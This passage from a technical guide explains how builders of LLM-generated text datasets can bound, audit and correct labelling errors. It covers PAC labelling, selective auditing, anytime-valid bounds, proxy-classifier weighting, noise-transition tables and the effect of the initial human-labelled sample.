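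*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost by placing a slower, more accurate reasoning model between the fast model and the expert. Two thresholds send the easiest items to the fast model, the hardest to the expert and the rest to the reasoning model. With a 5% limit, the method saved 46% to 86% of the cost of expert labelling on five benchmarks of exam questions, mathematics, logic puzzles and programming. PAC labelling with only one of the two models saved 41% to 75%.

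These savings aren't directly comparable with Candès and colleagues' because Zeng and colleagues priced an expert's answer as a fixed amount of model output. They also didn't count the expert answers needed to set the thresholds. Their uncertainty score in these figures came from the probabilities the model gave to its own words. When the score was instead a confidence rating that the model generated, PAC labelling of the logic puzzles saved 1% with the fast model, but with the reasoning model it cost 22% more than using experts for everything.

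### Limits on the labels nobody checks

PAC labelling counts errors over the whole dataset, including the part that experts labelled, so the error rate in the machine-labelled part can be much higher than the limit. Under the simple 10% rule, for instance, GPT-4o labelled 17.8% of the political articles, and 3.0% of the whole dataset was mislabelled. That is below the 5% limit, but it means that about one in six of GPT-4o's labels was wrong. This matters to a builder who would rather replace the doubtful texts with newly generated ones than pay experts to label them, because the limit no longer applies once those texts are removed.

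*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that limits the share of errors among only the accepted machine labels. Experts label a random calibration sample, and the program finds the texts in it that the machine mislabelled. It then uses the uncertainty scores of those texts to estimate how many wrong labels would pass any given cut-off.

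For example, suppose 500 of 5,000 machine labels are wrong, and a cut-off would accept 20% of the known mistakes. It would then let through about 100 wrong labels. If 2,500 labels pass the cut-off in total, about 4% of them are wrong. The program chooses the loosest cut-off that keeps this estimate within the limit.

In one test, Qwen3-32B got 21.4% of multiple-choice exam questions wrong. With 1,000 calibration labels and a 10% error limit, the method accepted 72.4% of the answers, and 10.0% of those were wrong. When Huang and colleagues ran PAC labelling on a set of images, also with a 10% limit, 12.9% of the machine labels it kept were wrong.

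However, Huang and colleagues' limit holds only on average over many repetitions, and a builder usually makes a dataset once. On the exam questions, 48% of individual runs exceeded the 10% limit. Most of those exceeded it only slightly, and 90% of all runs stayed below 11.4%. With 100 calibration labels, 90% of runs stayed below 13.9%.

The weakness of an average guarantee is clearest when the calibration sample contains no mistakes. At a 5% limit, the formula then accepts every label in the dataset after only 19 correct calibration labels. By the audit sample calculation, almost 15% of the labels could still be wrong after 19 texts without an error. A builder who needs confidence in one specific dataset should also audit the accepted labels.

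*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for limiting the share of the machine's mistakes that escape review. An expert reads every text whose confidence score is below a threshold and checks a small random sample of the others. The method works on texts one at a time or in batches.

When the expert finds an error below the threshold, the threshold drops slightly, so the expert reads less. An error in a spot check raises the threshold sharply, because it represents many errors that nobody has read. With a 10% limit and spot checks on 10% of the confident labels, an error found in a spot check moves the threshold 80 times as far as one found below it.

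This method needs no assumptions about where errors occur or whether the confidence scores are any good, but it does need plenty of errors to learn from. The share that escapes can differ from the target by up to

$$\frac{1/\eta + 1/\gamma}{\text{expected number of errors}}$$

where γ is the share of confident labels that the expert spot-checks and η sets how far the threshold moves each time. If 2% of 5,600 labels are wrong, there are 112 errors. With γ at 10%, the second term alone then allows a deviation of about nine percentage points, which nearly doubles a 10% limit. For datasets with few errors, Gibbs and colleagues offer a version that limits the wrong labels that escape as a share of all texts.

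In tests on the political articles and global-warming headlines from the PAC labelling study, the share of errors that went undetected stayed close to the target. A more elaborate version of the method saved the most reading, and often did nearly as well as the best fixed threshold chosen with full knowledge of the errors.

A 5% limit means something different in each method. In a dataset of 5,600 texts with 560 wrong labels, PAC labelling may leave 280 errors. If Huang and colleagues' method accepted 4,000 of the labels, about 200 of those could be wrong. Gibbs and colleagues' main method would leave about 28 errors but require much more reading.

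*Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) points out that PAC labelling and Huang and colleagues' method need an expert-labelled sample that represents the texts they are applied to. A builder who changes the prompt or the generator partway through therefore needs a new sample. The paper describes a method for labelling cell types in which experts review random cases throughout, so its limits hold even if the incoming cases change.

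### Stopping when the bound is low enough

An ordinary 95% bound assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so its guarantee doesn't hold if a reviewer keeps reading until the bound drops below the limit. For a limit of 5%, the bound drops low enough after 59 texts with no errors, 93 with one, 124 with two or 153 with three. A reviewer who calculates the bound at all four points would pass a dataset with just over 5% of its labels wrong about 11% of the time, and doing so at more points would raise that figure.

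Anytime-valid bounds hold however often the reviewer looks at them and whenever the reviewer stops. They treat the audit as a series of bets. To test whether 8% of the labels could be wrong, a program starts with an imaginary dollar and bets on each text at odds that would be fair if the true rate were 8%. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning one dollar into $20 is at most one in 20, so if the program reaches $20, it rules out 8%. The program repeats this for other rates, and the rates it has not ruled out form the interval.

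The extra freedom used to require many more checks. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of wrong labels among 33,403 species labels from Kenyan wildlife records, to within two percentage points at 95.5% confidence. An older anytime-valid method needed a median of 4,021 expert checks, about one label in eight, and theirs needed 603.

Their method uses the corrections so far to predict how often each species label is wrong at each camera station. It then directs more checks to large groups of records where the prediction is uncertain. When they kept the new bound but chose records at random, they needed 814 checks. Most of the saving therefore came from the new bound, which a builder can use with texts chosen at random.

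In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) use several LLM judges to make the estimate more precise. They tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human judgements about which of two chatbot answers is better. Estimating the average human judgement to within about five percentage points took about 870 human labels, compared with 1,100 for the best earlier method. A builder could use the method to estimate the share of labels that are wrong, though it doesn't correct them.

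Gao and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which items people should label. In a simulation, choosing items on which the LLM judges disagreed was markedly worse than choosing at random. Another method used earlier human labels to learn where human judgement was hardest to predict, and it needed about 10% fewer labels than random choice. Labelling texts on which checkers disagree may be a good way to find errors, but it is a poor way to measure how common they are.

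### Averages can hide a bad class

A limit on the average error rate only weakly limits the error rate of any one class. A 5% limit on 5,600 texts allows 280 wrong labels. If the dataset has 18 classes of equal size, each contains about 311 texts, so one class could be 90% wrong while the dataset stays within the limit. An audit of 300 texts includes about 17 from each class, and even if all 17 are labelled correctly, the class's error rate could still be as high as 16%. Showing that every class is at most 1% wrong would take about 300 correctly labelled texts per class, or 5,400 in all, nearly the whole dataset.

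Huang and colleagues saw this problem in their exam questions. The accepted answers met the 10% limit overall, but those on machine learning did not. Applying the method to each subject separately fixed this, but each subject then needs its own calibration labels.

Some errors also change a score more than others. In Lin and colleagues' wildlife records, the original labels gave a diversity score of 8.16, and the corrected labels gave 4.94. Mistaking cattle for a lion adds a rare species to the count, whereas confusing two common, closely related species hardly changes the score. Lin and colleagues therefore focus checks on the corrections that could change the final score most. They can also compute bounds directly for some scores, including the average precision of the three worst classes.

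Most builders care most about the task model's accuracy, and none of these methods bounds it. In Khan and Misri's experiment, confusable errors lowered accuracy more than an equal number of random ones, but an audit would have given both datasets the same error rate. Huang and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on artificial data, with and without machine labels that their method had accepted. Adding these labels raised accuracy by 4.7 points for one classifier, 2.6 for another and 0.3 for the third, even though about 9% to 10% of the labels were wrong in each case.

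All the guarantees also assume that the expert's labels are correct. An expert who mislabels 2% of the texts will report about 2% errors even in a perfect dataset, and one who misunderstands a class the same way as the LLM will approve its mistakes. The expert must also be able to mark texts as out of scope. Otherwise, they have to put every fragment and stray title into one of the classes, and some of them will count as correctly labelled.

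## Whether to believe the generator or the checker

An audit measures how many labels are wrong, but it doesn't show which label to keep when the generation-time label and a checker disagree. One argument favours the checker because its answer depends on the text itself, while the generation-time label only records a request. He et al. took this side when they advised builders to ignore the class named in the prompt. The other argument favours the generator because current LLMs usually write text of the requested class, whereas a proxy classifier has learned the task from perhaps 180 examples. The prompt would add nothing to a perfect checker's judgment, but proxy classifiers make mistakes, so the prompt is still useful evidence and the dispute is about how much weight to give it.

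### What the weight does

The formula that Chung and colleagues used gives the class named in the prompt a bonus of w and multiplies every proxy confidence by 1 − w. Let p<sub>s</sub> be the confidence in the class named in the prompt and p<sub>j</sub> the confidence in another class. Class j can win only if (1 − w)p<sub>j</sub> is greater than w + (1 − w)p<sub>s</sub>, which simplifies to

$$p_j - p_s > \frac{w}{1-w}$$

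The last column of the table applies to tasks with two classes whose confidences add up to 1:

| w | Lead that another class needs | Confidence it needs with two classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | no label changes |

At w = 0, the proxies alone determine the label. If confidences lie between 0 and 1, one class's confidence can't exceed another's by more than 1, so no label changes once w reaches 0.5. The useful values of w are all below 0.5, so 0.3 is a more conservative setting than it looks.

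The same w is also stricter on tasks with many classes. In a sample of 180 chatbot requests on 18 topics, each proxy has about ten positive examples and 170 negative ones. Its confidence should average about 0.06, so a lead of 0.43 may be rare. This could partly explain why partial review helped less on such tasks, although Chung and colleagues suggest that the proxies were less accurate there.

Chung and colleagues report no comparison of different values of w, and the effect of w depends on the scale of the confidences, which they don't specify. Training a support vector classifier pushes raw scores towards +1 or above for positive examples and −1 or below for negative ones, so in a clear case the top-scoring class leads by about 2. On that scale, the classifier would overturn the generation-time label in a clear case at any w below two-thirds, and a w of 0.3 would do little to protect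 that label.

A formula for the best weight exists for a closely related method. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Distillation*, trained image classifiers on a mix of each picture's unreliable label and the prediction of a model that had learned from a small clean dataset. They proved that the mix comes closest to the true labels when the weight on the unreliable label is

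$$\frac{R_s}{R_s + R_y}$$

where R<sub>y</sub> is the average squared error of the unreliable labels and R<sub>s</sub> is that of the model's predictions. By this formula, 0.3 is the right weight when the generation-time labels have about 2.3 times the squared error of the proxies. That may fit GPT-3's labels for grammaticality, but it is unlikely to fit a current LLM on an easy task. If the generation-time labels are the more accurate source, the best weight is above 0.5, and Chung and colleagues' rule would then change nothing.

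The proof assumes that the two sources' errors are unrelated. It also concerns soft labels, which give each class a probability, such as 70% "background" and 30% "objective". The classifier trains on the mix, so even a low-confidence prediction from the clean model has some effect. Chung and colleagues' rule instead keeps only the class with the highest score.

### When correction does harm

Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong. A checker changes a share r of those to the right class, and it changes a share f of the correct labels to a wrong one. It fixes er of the dataset and spoils (1 − e)f, so it helps only if

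$$e > \frac{f}{r+f}$$

For a checker that fixes 60% of the wrong labels and spoils 3% of the correct ones, the break-even error rate is 0.03/0.63, or about 4.8%. This is its effect on 5,600 texts:

| Labels wrong before | Fixed | Spoiled | Labels wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 (3%) | 101 | 163 | 230 (4.1%) |
| 267 (4.8%) | 160 | 160 | 267 (4.8%) |
| 560 (10%) | 336 | 151 | 375 (6.7%) |
| 1,680 (30%) | 1,008 | 118 | 790 (14.1%) |

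A checker that leaves 97% of the correct labels alone therefore damages a dataset whose labels are already 97% accurate. The same arithmetic applies to LLM checkers. The counts for SynthAVE imply that its panel of 21 judges would break even if about 4.6% of the labels were wrong, which is not far below the actual 7.4%.

This probably explains why proxy relabelling could lower accuracy on SST-2. Most of GPT-3's sentiment labels were already right, so the proxies could fix only a few errors but could wrongly change thousands of correct labels. Chung and colleagues don't report r or f, but their results show that mistakes by the simulated reviewer can't be the whole explanation. Label accuracy also fell in some cases, and they measured it against that reviewer's own labels, so the proxies were departing from the reviewer's judgement.

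The kind of error matters as well as the error rate. Ye, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, presented SiDyP, which finds likely labels for a text from the labels of similar texts and then refines them with a generative model. In their tests, it raised the accuracy of BERT classifiers trained on LLM labels by about 7% on average. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, got a very different result on 12,000 news articles. They compared SiDyP with Docta, which takes a vote among similar texts, and with their own method, CANOLA. The table gives the percentage of labels that were wrong before and after correction:

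| Source of the labels | Before | Docta | SiDyP | CANOLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier trained on some correct labels | 12.3 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| Correct labels spread to similar texts | 16.0 | 12.8 | 12.3 | 10.7 |
| An LLM, Qwen2.5-7B | 19.0 | 22.1 | 29.9 | 16.3 |
| LLM-written labelling rules | 44.1 | 33.6 | 29.8 | 16.4 |

Docta reduced the errors in labels that were 12.3% wrong but added errors to the LLM's labels, which were 19% wrong. On a second dataset, where the LLM mislabelled 40% of the texts, Docta raised the error rate to 48.4%. This is probably because an LLM makes the same mistake on similar texts, so their wrong labels outvote the correct ones. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced CANOLA, and the LLM labelled existing texts instead of writing new ones. Still, the result suggests that repeated errors cause errors in correction methods as well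 as detectors when they learn only from the dataset's own labels.

A builder near the break-even point can have a person settle the disagreements. In the 3% case above, the checker would propose about 264 changes that either fix or spoil a label. Reading those texts would take about two hours at the pace of Yotkova and colleagues' annotators. If the person judged them all correctly, the number of wrong labels would fall from 168 to 67 instead of rising to 230.

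### Putting the proxy's scores on a usable scale

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the labels it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, showed why calibration matters when one source gives only a label and the other gives probabilities. In their experiments, people gave the labels and image classifiers gave the probabilities. People mislabelled 4.6% of one set of pictures and the classifier mislabelled 6.1%, but combining the two left only 2.9% mislabelled.

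The classifier's confidence makes this possible. If both sources give only a class name, a weighted vote always follows the one with more weight, so it can't beat the better source. The same problem arises when an LLM checker returns a class name without a confidence.

The scale of a classifier's confidences also affects how much its answers count in the combination. When Kerrigan and colleagues made a classifier overconfident without changing any of its answers, the combination's error rate approached the classifier's, and when they made it underconfident, the rate approached the people's. Calibration took very few labels. With one classifier, ten labelled pictures reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 5.2 to 3.0 percentage points, and 5,000 did hardly any better. But those classifiers had already learned from large training sets, so proxies may need more labels.

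Anyone calibrating a support vector classifier with a logistic curve needs to fit the curve to scores for texts the classifier didn't train on. A standard BERT embedding contains 768 numbers, enough for a linear classifier to separate 180 texts almost perfectly however they are labelled, so its scores on its training texts would make it look much more accurate than it is.

### Which classes get confused

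A single w treats every possible correction alike, but LLMs make some errors more often than others. Ye and colleagues had LLMs label the relation between two things in a sentence, such as cause and effect. About half the labels were wrong, but the error rate varied widely by class, and the mistakes followed relationships between classes. The pattern looked similar across three LLMs.

The simplest response is a separate w for each class. *CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022) combines annotators' labels with a classifier's predictions, using weights based on measured accuracy. Each source's weight is 1 minus the ratio of its error rate to the error rate of always guessing the most common class. With five equally common classes, that guess is wrong 80% of the time, so labels with a 10% error rate get a weight of 0.875 and a proxy with a 20% error rate gets 0.75. A builder could use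 the initial sample to compare the two sources class by class.

A noise-transition table gives more detail by recording, for each true class, how often the generation-time label names each class. Kerrigan and colleagues' method uses Bayes' rule. It multiplies the proxy's confidence in each class by the matching entry in the table and chooses the class with the largest product.

Suppose the sample shows that 90% of the true "background" sentences came from prompts that asked for "background", as did 40% of the true "objective" sentences but only 2% of the true "methods" sentences. The next table compares two sentences written for "background" prompts:

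| Class | Table entry | Sentence A: confidence | Sentence A: product | Sentence B: confidence | Sentence B: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| background | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.180 | 0.20 | 0.180 |
| objective | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.280 | 0.10 | 0.040 |
| methods | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.70 | 0.014 |

With w at 0.3, both sentences would change class, because the proxies favour another class by 0.50. Bayes' rule moves only sentence A, to "objective", because the LLM often writes an "objective" sentence when the prompt asks for "background". Sentence B stays in "background" because the LLM almost never writes a "methods" sentence for that prompt.

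In *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a version in which the table can differ from item to item. They deliberately mislabelled 20% of several datasets. When a classifier alone corrected the suspicious labels, 9.9% of the labels on news articles and 6.4% of those on headlines were still wrong. Combining the classifier with the original label reduced these figures to 6.8% and 1.7%. On a collection of source code, the classifier alone raised the error rate to 30.8%, while the combination left it at 19.9%. The errors were artificial, but the results are good evidence against setting w to 0.

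Bayes' rule in this simple form assumes that the two sources err independently within each class. Generated text may break that assumption, because when an LLM only partly fulfils a request, the text lies near the boundary between two classes, where the proxy is also unsure. The rule then gives too much weight to the generation-time label.

The table is also hard to estimate from a small sample. With 18 classes it has 324 entries, and a sample of 180 has about ten texts for each row. Many entries will be zero by chance, and a zero rules out that correction however confident the proxy is. Kerrigan and colleagues avoid this by starting from a plausible table and adjusting it with the labelled examples. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) describes a way to estimate a similar table for LLM quality ratings without human labels, by comparing the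 ratings of neighbouring texts. The method assumes that neighbours' errors are independent, which is unlikely to hold when a batch of generated texts shares the same mistake.

### Training through the table

A builder can also use the table without choosing a winner for any text. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, call their version Gold Loss Correction. Applied to generated text, it would work like this:

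1. Train a classifier on the generated texts with their generation-time labels.
2. Run it on the human-labelled sample. For each true class, average its predictions to get one row of the table.
3. Train the task model to predict the true class. For each unread text, convert its prediction through the table into a prediction of the generation-time label, and compare that with the actual one.
4. Train on the human-labelled texts in the ordinary way, without the table.

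If 40% of "objective" sentences come from "background" prompts, the task model can call such a sentence "objective" without a large penalty.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on SST-2 with about 390 trusted labels. They randomly corrupted between none and half of the other labels and averaged the results. A model trained only on the trusted reviews had an error rate of 45.4% on test reviews. Mixing its predictions with the noisy labels, as Li, Yang and colleagues had proposed, gave 43.4%. Training on all the labels without correction gave 27.5%, and training through the table gave 24.2%.

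The trusted labels were therefore far more useful for measuring the errors than for training a second classifier. However, the models were simple ones that averaged word vectors learned from scratch, and a proxy built on BERT embeddings should learn much more from 390 reviews. The artificial errors also followed a table exactly, which favours the method. *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning* (2019) objects that such a table is the same for the whole dataset, while real errors depend on the individual item. For example, sentences that begin "The purpose of this study was" are far more likely than other "background" sentences to have the wrong label.

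CANOLA also trains through a table, but it estimates the table without human labels and then corrects the dataset. In each round, it blends the model's predictions with the current labels and trains again. On pictures with 35.9% of the labels wrong, a weight of 0.8 on the model's predictions worked best. On the news articles, with 19% wrong, anything from 0.5 to 0.8 worked well. These weights aren't comparable with 1 − w, because ten rounds at 0.5 leave the original label with a direct share of only 0.1%. But they fit the expectation that a builder should trust the original labels more when fewer are wrong. Keeping soft labels between rounds also helped, leaving 21.2% of the picture labels wrong, compared with 28.7% when each round gave each picture a single class.

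### Models that learn the corrections

Veit, Alldrin and colleagues (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Large-Scale Datasets With Minimal Supervision*, trained a network to clean labels by giving it both the image and its noisy labels. The network adds its output to the original labels, so it only has to learn the corrections. Without any human-checked examples, it leaves the labels unchanged. The method improved on ordinary fine-tuning most clearly for classes in which 20% to 80% of the labels were false. But the network learned from about 40,000 checked images, over 200 times as many as a sample of 180.

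Proxy classifiers can use the same idea on a small scale. The builder adds one input per class to the embedding, set to 1 for the class named in the prompt and 0 for the others. Each proxy then learns its own bonus or penalty for every possible generation-time label. Chung and colleagues' formula is the special case in which the named class always gets the same bonus and the others get none. The learned version could account for a "background" prompt often producing an "objective" sentence, but it must learn as many values as a noise-transition table has entries. Kerrigan and colleagues found that a similarly flexible model was sometimes slightly more accurate than their Bayes' rule method but needed many more labels.

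### Choosing the weight from the sample

With only 180 labels, choosing a single w is more realistic than learning hundreds of bonuses. The builder scores each fifth of the sample with proxies trained on the other four, then calibrates the scores. The builder then applies the formula with several values of w and compares the results with the human labels. Setting w to 0.5 gives the results without any adjustment.

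Suppose 18 of the 180 generation-time labels are wrong, and the comparison gives these results:

| w | Wrong labels fixed | Correct labels spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 20 | −6 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best weight is 0.3, but 0.2 and 0.4 are within two texts of it, so we can't tell from this sample which is best. The result of ten labels fixed and three spoiled could also be luck. If a correction were equally likely to fix or spoil a label, a split at least that favourable would occur about one time in 20, and picking the best of several weights makes a lucky result more likely.

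With an error rate of 3%, the sample would contain only about five wrong labels. To pass the same one-in-20 test, the proxies would have to correct all five without making any correct label wrong. A builder with such a dataset should usually keep the generation-time labels and have a person read the texts on which the proxies disagree most strongly.

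## How much depends on the first sample

A different sample of 180 texts from the same dataset might have led to a different weight and would certainly have produced different proxies. Every change the proxies make to the unread texts depends on the initial sample, so an accident in a few dozen labels can affect thousands of texts.

### Too few examples of each class

With 18 chatbot topics and a sample of 90, a proxy learns its topic from about five positive examples and 85 negative ones. If all 18 topics are equally common, about two of them will have two examples or fewer. Many boundaries separate five texts from 85 others, and which one the proxy learns depends on what the five have in common. If four of the five weather requests mention rain, the proxy may partly learn to recognise rain.

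Chung and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. On emotional tweets, medical sentences and chatbot requests, model accuracy rose little when the simulated reviewer inspected 270 texts instead of 90, then jumped when the reviewer labelled everything. Chung and colleagues suggest that accurate proxies may be hard to train when there are many classes. However, the medical sentences have only five classes and the tweets six, so a sample of 270 contains about 54 or 45 examples per class. That is three times as many as for the chatbot topics, and the gains were still small.

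The embeddings may have limited the classifier more than the number of labels did. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) reports that, with 512 labels, a linear classifier on fixed embeddings reached 82.9% accuracy on SST-2, while fine-tuning the whole model reached 92.9%. Naser Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, trained linear classifiers on 4,000 SST-2 sentences and got 77.4% with a small embedding model from 2021 and 90.8% with one from 2026. Replacing BERT's embeddings with current ones may therefore help more than reading another hundred texts, and it takes no human time.

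In the same study, linear classifiers on unmodified embeddings needed 50 to 100 labels per class to get close to their best accuracy. That result was for two classes, so 100 to 200 labels in total. If the same rate holds for more classes, a builder would need 300 to 600 labels for six classes and 900 to 1,800 for 18. At the upper end, an LLM checker makes more sense because it needs no examples.

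The number of classes is only a rough guide to how many labels are needed, because some classes are easier to tell apart than others. In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) measured how many labels a small fine-tuned model needed to overtake the prompted LLMs of the time. It took about 40 labels in total, or three per topic, on a dataset with 14 topics, but 350 on SST-2, a sentiment dataset with two classes. This is partly because LLMs are already good at sentiment.

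The most direct evidence on sample size comes from preference pairs. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained a linear classifier on up to 1,000 labelled pairs of chatbot answers. They used it to label up to 50,000 more pairs, then trained an LLM on those. The results began to improve after about 100 initial labels and levelled off after 500.

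They also compared training on classifier labels with training directly on the human labels, which the label-replacement experiment did not do. With 500 human labels, LLMs trained on the 50,000 classifier-labelled pairs beat LLMs trained directly on the 500 in four of five comparisons, though one of the wins was by less than half a point. Direct training caught up somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels. Although another LLM judged the answers and these pairs had no generation-time labels to correct, the result suggests that using a few hundred human labels to train a classifier, which then labels more data, can work better than training an LLM on those labels alone.

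### Kinds of text that the sample misses

A random sample of n texts contains none of a kind that makes up a share p of the dataset with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To have a chance C of including at least one, the builder needs

$$n = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

*Better Together, in the Right Order* (2026) credits this formula to the software-testing researcher Hamlet. The table applies it to a dataset of 5,600 texts:

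| Share of the dataset | Texts of this kind | Missing from 90 | Missing from 180 | Missing from 270 | Sample for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 280 | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 59 |
| 2% | 112 | 16% | 3% | 0.4% | 149 |
| 1% | 56 | 40% | 16% | 7% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 28 | 64% | 41% | 26% | 598 |

A linear classifier seldom learns much from one example. If the builder wants at least five examples of a kind that makes up 1% of the dataset, a sample of 270 has only about a 14% chance of containing them. Out-of-scope items are often this rare. Chung and colleagues found five among 360 generated headlines.

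Proxies give confidences even for texts unlike anything in the sample. They give the highest confidence, which can be very high, to whichever class the text happens to resemble. The bonus for the generation-time label gives some protection when that label is right, but the sample can correct a wrong label only by luck.

### The luck of the draw

Chung and colleagues don't report how much their results differed between the five samples that they drew from each dataset. Ahmadnia, Yousefi Jordehi and colleagues (2025), in *Active Few-Shot Learning for Text Classification*, fine-tuned two small language models on a few labelled news articles and repeated each test. They chose the articles either at random or by grouping all the articles into as many clusters as they had labels to spend and labelling the one nearest each centre. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation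 between runs:

| Model and choice of articles | 10 labels | 20 labels | 50 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5, random | 71.8 ± 6.3 | 87.3 ± 1.2 | 88.4 ± 1.2 | 89.3 ± 0.7 |
| FLAN-T5, by cluster | 86.9 ± 0.7 | 86.3 ± 1.4 | 88.4 ± 2.1 | 89.1 ± 0.3 |
| BART, random | 75.1 ± 7.3 | 80.9 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 1.0 | 86.8 ± 1.2 |
| BART, by cluster | 61.4 ± 0.3 | 75.9 ± 11.9 | 86.3 ± 0.4 | 86.6 ± 1.5 |

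With ten random articles, two builders following the same procedure could easily end up ten points apart. With 100 articles, or 25 per class, the standard deviation was about one point. An initial sample of 180 averages fewer than 25 examples per class if a task has eight or more classes.

Results on harder tasks stay unstable at larger sample sizes. Khan and Misri fine-tuned Laya on two different selections of 564 texts and got accuracies of 78.7% and 80.9%. Four runs on the full 2,818 texts were within 0.1 points of each other. Both selections contained at least one text for every answer to every question, so a missing answer didn't cause the gap. Randomness in training may have caused part of it. A linear support vector classifier has much less of that randomness, so these figures probably overstate how much proxies would vary. But *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*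 (2024) found that the choice of texts to label mattered consistently for most of its models and datasets.

A builder who wants a reliable result needs to plan for an unlucky sample. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova repeated each fine-tuning test 100 times and measured how many labels a small model needed for a poor run, one standard deviation below its average, to beat a good run of the LLM. On average, this took two to three times as many labels as beating the LLM's average. On a dataset of questions in six classes, the number rose from 30 to 50 against an LLM given only instructions, and from 250 to 600 against one also given labelled examples.

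### Sampling by cluster

Clustering spreads the sample across the dataset, which should reduce the risk of missing a group of similar texts. *Addressing practical challenges in Active Learning via a hybrid query strategy* (2021) uses clustering to draw a first sample of up to 2% of the dataset, which would be 112 of 5,600 texts. In Ahmadnia and colleagues' test, clustering helped FLAN-T5 greatly at ten labels and hurt BART almost as much. BART got a bad result every time, as its standard deviation of 0.3 shows. Choosing cluster centres makes the sample more repeatable, but it can still be poor. With 50 or more labels, clustering and random sampling worked about equally well.

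Clusters often follow topics more closely than they follow the classes the builder cares about. Naser Moghadasi compared the embeddings of sentence pairs with the same sentiment and pairs with opposite sentiments. On a similarity scale from −1 to 1, pairs with the same sentiment were only 0.003 to 0.064 more similar on average. For six emotions, the gap was at most 0.017 in the three embedding models tested. "This film is superb" and "This film is dreadful" differ only in the word that decides the label. A linear classifier can learn to give that difference a large weight, but clustering has no labels to learn from. Clusters of generated movie reviews may therefore cover every genre without covering both sentiments equally well. For the same reason, it is risky to copy the label of a cluster's central text to the whole cluster.

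Cluster sampling is most useful as a supplement to a random sample. After reading the random sample, a builder can cluster the whole dataset and read one text from each cluster the sample missed. Picking that text at random is better than taking the one at the centre, because central texts are the most typical and seldom lie near a boundary between classes.

An LLM can also choose the first sample. In *ActiveLLM* (2024), GPT-4 picked the first 50 movie reviews for people to label, and a program then picked the texts the classifier was least sure about. This worked better than starting without GPT-4's picks, but the advantage was gone by about 100 labels. Using an LLM to choose a sample of 180 is therefore probably not worth the trouble.

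### Sampling before generation has finished

If a builder labels the first few hundred texts while the LLM is still writing the others, the sample may be less varied than the full dataset. The early texts in Chung and colleagues' pilots were less varied because logit suppression had nothing to suppress at the start and grew more effective as the dataset grew. The program also started adding earlier generated texts to the prompts as examples only after the first round.

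Early sampling is harmless if the builder uses the same prompts and settings throughout, with no suppression and no recycled examples, because the first 500 texts are then as varied as any other 500. If anything changes during generation, the builder should wait until the end to sample, or include texts from every stage.

### Classes that come from the wrong prompt

Label replacement can leave a class with plenty of texts that nearly all sound alike. Suppose a builder asks for 1,120 sentences from medical papers in each of the five classes. All the "objective" prompts produce "objective" sentences, but so do 800 of the "background" prompts, and those 800 sentences all begin "The purpose of this study was". A random sample of 180 would contain about 62 true "objective" sentences, 26 of them from those 800, and only about ten true "background" sentences.

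The "objective" proxy could then rely too heavily on the opening. It would still move the 800 sentences correctly, but it might assign low confidence to an "objective" sentence that is worded differently. The "background" proxy, by contrast, has the fewest examples to learn from because its class's prompt failed most often. Even with perfect corrections, about 42% of the "objective" texts in the final dataset would share one opening.

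Reading a fixed number of texts from each prompt (stratifying by prompt) guarantees that the sample covers every prompt, but not that it has enough examples of every true class. The builder can count the true classes after the first batch and read more texts from the prompts that produced the rare ones. Reading more texts won't fix the wording of the finished dataset, so the builder also needs to generate new "background" sentences with a better prompt and remove some of the near-identical "objective" ones.

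### When the proxies choose what to read next

In Chung and colleagues' method, the reviewer reads only one random sample, so the proxies have no influence on what the reviewer sees. They gain influence if the builder adds a second batch of texts that the proxies are unsure about. A proxy that is confidently wrong about some kind of text won't pick it for review, so nobody corrects the mistake and the retrained proxy repeats it. *DEUCE* (2025) calls this the missed cluster effect and traces its discovery in text classification to 2006.

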